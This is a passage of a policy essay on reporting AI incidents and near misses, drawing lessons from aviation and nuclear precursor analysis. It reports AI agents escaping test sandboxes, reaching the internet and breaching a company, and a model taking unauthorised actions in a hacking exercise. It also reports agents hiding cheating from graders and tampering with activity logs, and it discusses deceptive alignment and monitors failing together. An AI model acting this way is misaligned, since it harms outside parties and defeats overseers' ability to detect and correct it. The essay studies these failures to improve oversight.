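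OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, as Kara, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, notes in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But it is unclear whether the law required this. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Under the interpretation in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the breach. It might still have had a duty to report because of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if that model was already on sale in Europe.

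The EU law also mostly excludes near misses. Gomez and colleagues find that all four of the law's categories of serious incident require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. The rules do not require an independent investigation after a company reports, or make the company share what it learned with other developers.

### Requiring reports of near misses

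Kara recommends that governments require companies to report near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the internet access of 26 May, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the breach. The team that saw the access might not have recognised it as reportable, and the state might not have acted on a report, but the duty would have given OpenAI's leaders a reason to ask their teams about such events.

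Some evidence suggests that reporting mandates work. Wei and Heim describe a study by Kesari (2023) of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care to avoid breaches they would have to report. That benefit would come from accountability, and it doesn't show that companies learned from one another's reports.

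Kesari also found that companies took advantage of narrow wording. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Similarly, when American rules on reporting safety defects were vague, carmakers denied that problems were defects or were related to safety. An AI company could do the same with a phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk".

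Near misses would be harder to police than data breaches. A regulator can learn of a hidden data breach when people whose data was stolen complain, but an agent that reaches the internet and does no damage has no victims to report it. California's penalties are also a weak deterrent. The final version of SB 53 cut the fine for "catastrophic" incidents from $10 million to $1 million, according to San Francisco Public Press. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

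The Frontier Model Forum argues that reporting rules should be precisely scoped, since rules that are too broad produce information nobody can act on. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, but health care's experience suggests the concern is reasonable. Arnold and Llerena propose ways to lower the burden without excluding near misses. Companies could send a short notice first and the details later, or combine less urgent events into periodic, anonymised reports. A legislature could also let an agency revise the list of reportable events as it learns which ones matter.

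For serious enough incidents and near misses, Kara also wants independent investigations and rules on what data developers must preserve. METR and Redwood Research worked within limits that OpenAI set, whereas the NTSB does not need an airline's permission to ask why its managers ignored a warning. AI investigators would need similar legal powers, and developers would need to have kept the logs.

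Congress may decide how much of this the states can do. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the proposed FRONTIER Act, the bill would introduce federal incident reporting and independent audits, and override state law for three specific functions.

### Who would receive the reports

The software industry has proposed a voluntary reporting system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted the proposal, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published it. SAFE would let AI developers and the organisations that use their systems share information about failures, mainly security failures, without each report leading to a lawsuit or a scandal.

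Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, reviews the SAFE proposal in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Accascina once clipped the edge of restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and reported the incident to ASRS. The report went to NASA, which had no commercial stake in it. SAFE has no equivalent independent recipient, because its participating organisations would control it, with governments and standards bodies as "non-controlling observers". Accascina also worries that members could keep lessons to themselves to avoid embarrassment. *Safe for Whom?* proposes keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public by default, as ASRS does.

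A reader, Justin Philip Flores, raised a more basic difficulty in the comments. Controllers and radar operators can see much of what aircraft do without a pilot's report, but an AI oversight body would depend on what companies chose to tell it. Accascina conceded the point but replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists. The NTSB learned of most of the close encounters over the Potomac from aircraft tracking data. AI companies have equivalent data in their logs, but only they can see it.

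McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and broaden the system later. Governments already know how to collect reports of software flaws, and companies object less to these reports because they don't usually describe harm to customers. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of AI incident and start with voluntary reporting. Starting with security incidents is probably the easiest way to get a reporting system running, but it could repeat what happened at OpenAI, where the security flaw was reported and the agents' behaviour was not. It might also miss cases like the visa applications, where nobody had attacked the model.

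### Immunity and its price

Kara recommends piloting a safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish those who report in good faith, within limits, for what they disclose. One objection is that this could let companies escape responsibility. After a summer in which AI agents escaped, Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents where they lost control of models (letter published by ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted binding federal standards because it did not expect voluntary transparency to be enough.

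Aviation's immunity is narrow, covering only prompt reports of inadvertent violations and never accidents. A similar rule for AI could have protected OpenAI over the internet access in May, if it had reported it promptly, but not over the breach in July. The rule would also have to specify whether a violation counts as inadvertent when a company's staff see an alert and let the test continue.

Immunity for a company also harms other people more than immunity for a pilot does. If it blocked private lawsuits, people injured by an AI system might get no compensation. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence while leaving them free to prove the same facts from other records. That would address the surveyed physicians' fear, though companies might then dispute which documents were part of the report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*,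 an earlier proposal, pairs safe harbours with legal sanctions for companies that misreport deliberately or negligently.

Confidentiality is harder to protect in AI than in aviation. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands by removing the name and flight number from a report. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so their rivals could often guess which company a report was about.

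### The White House process

The federal government began building its own reporting system in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, NIST and two other agencies published voluntary guidance that creates channels for sharing near misses as well as incidents. In early November, Hoefer described the government as still building the reporting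 system.

Companies have received mixed signals about what will happen if they report incidents. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration in mid-October as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. Yet according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such limits would bring the policy closer to the FAA's but would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, which is McGregor's main concern.

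The government also lacks an obvious equivalent of NASA. One candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. But in November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the centre passed companies' reports to the White House, companies would have much the same reason to hesitate to report as people in aviation had when the FAA collected reports itself.

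## Whether lessons carry over to new models and to catastrophes

An incident report can describe a model that its developer has already surpassed. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone outside the limits of a hacking exercise. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but in 9 of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Thirteen days later, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already developed two successors to Mythos 5 and was using the more capable one heavily inside the company.

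Aircraft designs last much longer. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and Boeing still makes versions of it.

### Why stable designs matter

*Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) argues that engineers cannot establish an airliner's reliability through tests and models alone. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, also by Downer, explains why. To build something that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to foresee whatever might go wrong that often. Making it ten times more reliable means foreseeing conditions that are ten times rarer, which their tests are less likely to include. The accident record implies that the critical systems of modern airliners average more than a billion hours between failures.

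A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows how far testing falls short of that. Suppose the trials are independent and each has the same unknown chance of failure, p. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is much lower. To show a rate below one in a billion hours, they would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand test aircraft more than 340 years of flying day and night.

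Tests can also leave out the conditions that matter most. In 1988 an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Downer (2010) recounts in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that Boeing had pressurised and depressurised a section of 737 fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design life, without producing a major crack. But the test section was new, properly bonded and dry, while the aircraft in Hawaii was 19 years old, had imperfectly bonded panels and flew in warm, salty air.

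Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", an accident caused by a belief that was reasonable at the time but false. Such accidents are more likely in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience to draw on, and they tend to recur until someone finds the false belief. They are also very instructive. After the Hawaiian accident, engineers revised their understanding of metal fatigue and changed how they maintain ageing aircraft. In Downer's account, airliners became so reliable because manufacturers spent decades studying failures and close calls while keeping their designs stable. Manufacturers often delayed or gave up promising new materials and layouts, so a lesson from one aircraft still applied to the next.

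Downer contrasts aviation with nuclear reactors, drilling platforms and deterrence systems, not with AI. If the argument extends to AI, rapid innovation should produce many surprising and instructive failures, but the lessons will expire sooner. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, make a similar point about AI without relying on Downer. When engineers argue that a system is safe, they traditionally assume that its design will stay fixed after they approve it. A company that builds a product on another company's language model can't assume this, because the model may change without notice.

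Aviation regulators have never managed to define exactly when a modified aircraft becomes a new design. The line is harder to draw for AI, since a little extra training can change a model's behaviour qualitatively. Suppose a model completes 300,000 tasks without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 100,000. The developer then replaces it with a new model, which completes 3,000 tasks without a serious failure. From those tasks alone, the bound is only 1 in 1,000. If the developer counted each old trial as a tenth of a new one, the total would be 33,000 trials and the bound would be 1 in 11,000. But the developer would have to guess that fraction, and the right one might be close to zero.

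AI developers can run trials much faster than Boeing can. That helps only if models behave in tests as they do in use, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Old incident records can also become harder to use. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if someone had created technology-based incident categories before transformers, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other".

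### Lessons that outlast a model

Some of aviation's best lessons had little to do with aircraft design. The sterile cockpit rule applies to any airliner, and the misunderstanding that led to the Dulles crash was about a chart and a phrase. Some lessons from AI incidents also apply across models. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time. It has since dropped that practice, which should protect outsiders from later models too. The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration, so correcting the partner's set-up would also help in tests of later models.

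Lessons about training can last too. If rewarding a model for finishing its tasks encourages it to get around restrictions, a developer that rewards the next model the same way should expect the same problem. The warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach showed that its teams had failed to communicate, which a new model would not fix.

The comparison with aviation has limits, though. The sterile cockpit rule still works because pilots are as easily distracted as they were in 1981. An AI agent does something like the pilot's job, but its abilities can change with every version. Keeping agents under test off the internet will remain sensible, but evidence that a particular sandbox can contain them may not hold for the next release. OpenAI blocked the escape routes it knew about in July, and agents found another within days.

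Rapid change is therefore a strong objection to using old incidents to predict what a new model will do, but a much weaker one to learning from them about access, monitoring, training and management. Those are also the things a company can most easily change.

### Catastrophes that allow no second attempt

Aviation could learn from its disasters because each one left most people alive. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) considers disasters that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to deal with poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics through long and often painful experience. Bostrom argues that trial and error can't work for existential risks, because there would be no opportunity to learn from the error. People would have to foresee new kinds of threat and be willing to pay for prevention before anything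 had happened. Institutions that developed in response to smaller risks may be bad at this.

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers have to get AI alignment right, meaning that a system's aims must match what they intend, on the "first critical try". This is the first time they operate a system so capable that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but argues that they could not correct a fatal mistake afterwards and that many of the problems would not appear naturally while systems were still too weak to be dangerous.

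One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system that deliberately behaves well to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky reasons that if this problem appears about midway through the sequence, about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. A milder, related problem has already appeared, since the models in the Hugging Face breach sometimes tried to hide cheating from automated graders. It is encouraging that developers have had this warning about deception well before any catastrophe, but by Yudkowsky's reasoning, there may still be no sign of many other problems.

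These arguments rule out waiting for a catastrophe and then investigating it, but not learning from near misses, which people survive by definition. Near-miss reporting would fail to prevent a catastrophe if no near misses came before it, as might happen in an accumulative collapse, or if the near misses had different causes from the catastrophe.

### Counting precursors

Nuclear engineers faced a version of this problem, because they can't let reactors melt down to learn from them. Downer argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2016) that experts can "know" jetliners in a way they can't know reactors. The nuclear industry partly solved the problem by studying precursors, events that could be the first steps toward a worse accident.

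In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut off emergency cooling water, but they noticed the open valve and isolated it after about 20 minutes. When a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the operators made much the same mistake but took over two hours to isolate the valve, and part of the core melted. Downer, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, treats Three Mile Island as a coincidence so unlikely that it would probably never happen the same way twice. Davis-Besse suggests that even such an accident can follow a recognisable warning.

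Supporters of near-miss reporting can make a similar case for AI. If a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail, events where only some fail should be more common and should usually come first. Investigators can study those events, find which safeguard prevented something worse, and strengthen it. They can learn this way without waiting for a catastrophe, even if some near misses don't resemble one.

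The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned this idea into a calculation. Its analysts take an event that has happened and estimate how likely it was, given what had already failed, to go on to damage the reactor core. They count the event as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million. Across many events, the basic formula is:

Expected accidents per year = precursors per year × probability that the remaining barriers fail

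In an invented example, AI agents escape from their sandboxes 20 times a year, and the remaining barriers have a 0.01 chance of failing each time. The expected number of disasters is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average. Over those five years, investigators would have about 100 escapes to study. Developers could halve the expected number of disasters by halving either the number of escapes or the chance that the remaining barriers fail.

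However, an average can hide large differences in risk between escapes. Suppose the barriers have a 0.001 chance of failing in each of 19 escapes and a 0.2 chance in the other one. The expected number of disasters is 0.219 a year, almost the same as before, but one escape accounts for over 90% of it, so a company could prevent the other 19 and barely reduce the danger. This is another reason not to rely on ratios of near misses to accidents.

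For AI, even the first number in the formula is uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues find that no system for monitoring AI near misses is in wide use, and they cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The second number is much harder to estimate. Nuclear analysts have long records of how often valves and pumps fail, but AI developers have no comparable records for their safeguards. Anthropic's report uses the phrase "somewhat likely to be mitigated", rather than a number, for catastrophic harm from "unknown pervasive misalignment" (roughly, a model with harmful aims that nobody has detected). One reader might take that to mean a 20% chance that the safeguards fail, and another 45%.

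The barriers may also fail together. Suppose an escaped agent still has to get past a monitor, a human reviewer and an emergency shutdown, each of which fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all three fail 1 time in 1,000, and 20 escapes a year lead to an expected 0.02 disasters a year. But if a shared weakness defeats all three at once 1 time in 20, the expected number is about one a year. The shared weakness could be the activity logs, if the monitor, the reviewer and whoever triggers the shutdown all rely on them. Agents in OpenAI's tests sometimes tried to tamper with their logs.

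The hardest question is whether a more capable system would produce the same precursors. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger. A weak agent may trip an alarm at the second barrier, while a stronger one may get past every barrier on its first attempt, leaving no partial failure to study. If reports of escapes fell after a new release, the new model might be safer, or it might be better at avoiding detection.

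Because of these gaps, nobody can yet use precursors to calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Developers can still use precursors to find weak barriers. They can also test whether two barriers share a weakness, even if they don't know the overall probability of catastrophe.

### Learning the wrong lesson

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses how organisations can learn from very few past cases. They can examine one event in great detail and from several points of view, as aviation engineers did after the accident in Hawaii. They can also treat the event as only one possible outcome and study the "near-histories" that almost happened.

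Rerunning an AI agent's task can show how often such near-histories would happen and help to find a cause. In AISI's 43 runs of its exercise, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions about 21% of the time. With enough reruns, developers might be able to estimate how often a particular safeguard fails, at least for one model in one setting.

March and colleagues also noticed that a near miss is ambiguous. When a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence that the danger was real, but also that the existing precautions were good enough to deal with it.

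*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people tend to find near misses reassuring. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had taken shortcuts under time pressure. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed because of a design flaw, and some that the same flaw appeared but the spacecraft survived by luck. Ratings of the manager were similar for the lucky escape and the success, and much lower for the failure. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. Those who learned that earlier drives had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to take the risk, although all participants had the same information about the probability of damage.

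A reporting system could therefore do harm if it filled a company's files with accounts of escapes that caused no damage. Whether it does depends partly on how people write the reports. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) found that people become more cautious when they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, but complacent when they see it as a disaster that did not happen. A useful report on an AI escape would explain what stopped the agent and whether the same thing would stop it next time.

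### What a clean record can show

Near-miss reports can settle narrow disputes even if they can't prove that AI is safe. Before 2026, people could reasonably doubt that an AI agent would break out of a test and attack an unrelated company. One well-documented case settled the question, though years without one could not have proved that agents would never do this. METR (2026), in a June progress report, uses individual incidents as evidence about whether agents would attempt harmful actions. It charts the incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly exceeded what the user wanted.

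Evidence of this kind can justify action without an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. AISI did not need such an estimate to stop giving models internet access by default. According to SC Media, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. The incidents may not have been the only reason, since Anthropic also cited greater general uncertainty.

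The absence of incidents is also evidence, and METR has used it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was more confident that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's claim that the same model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It found the company's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field.

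How informative such silence is depends on how likely a serious incident is to become public. If serious incidents become public 90% of the time, hearing of none cuts the odds that one has happened by 90%, but if they become public only 10% of the time, it cuts the odds by just 10%. A reliable duty to report would therefore make a year without reports more informative.

A clean safety record is evidence that safeguards work only if the safeguards are the reason for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called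 the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is better evidence of gaps in the company's case than of how dangerous the models were.

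If a model has caused no catastrophe because it couldn't, its record is little evidence about a successor that could. Anthropic's report nevertheless, in one place, treats experience with earlier models as a reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. That is reasonable to the extent that the models are alike, but they are least alike when capabilities jump, which is also when inability no longer prevents a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after the group had received extensive non-public data, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
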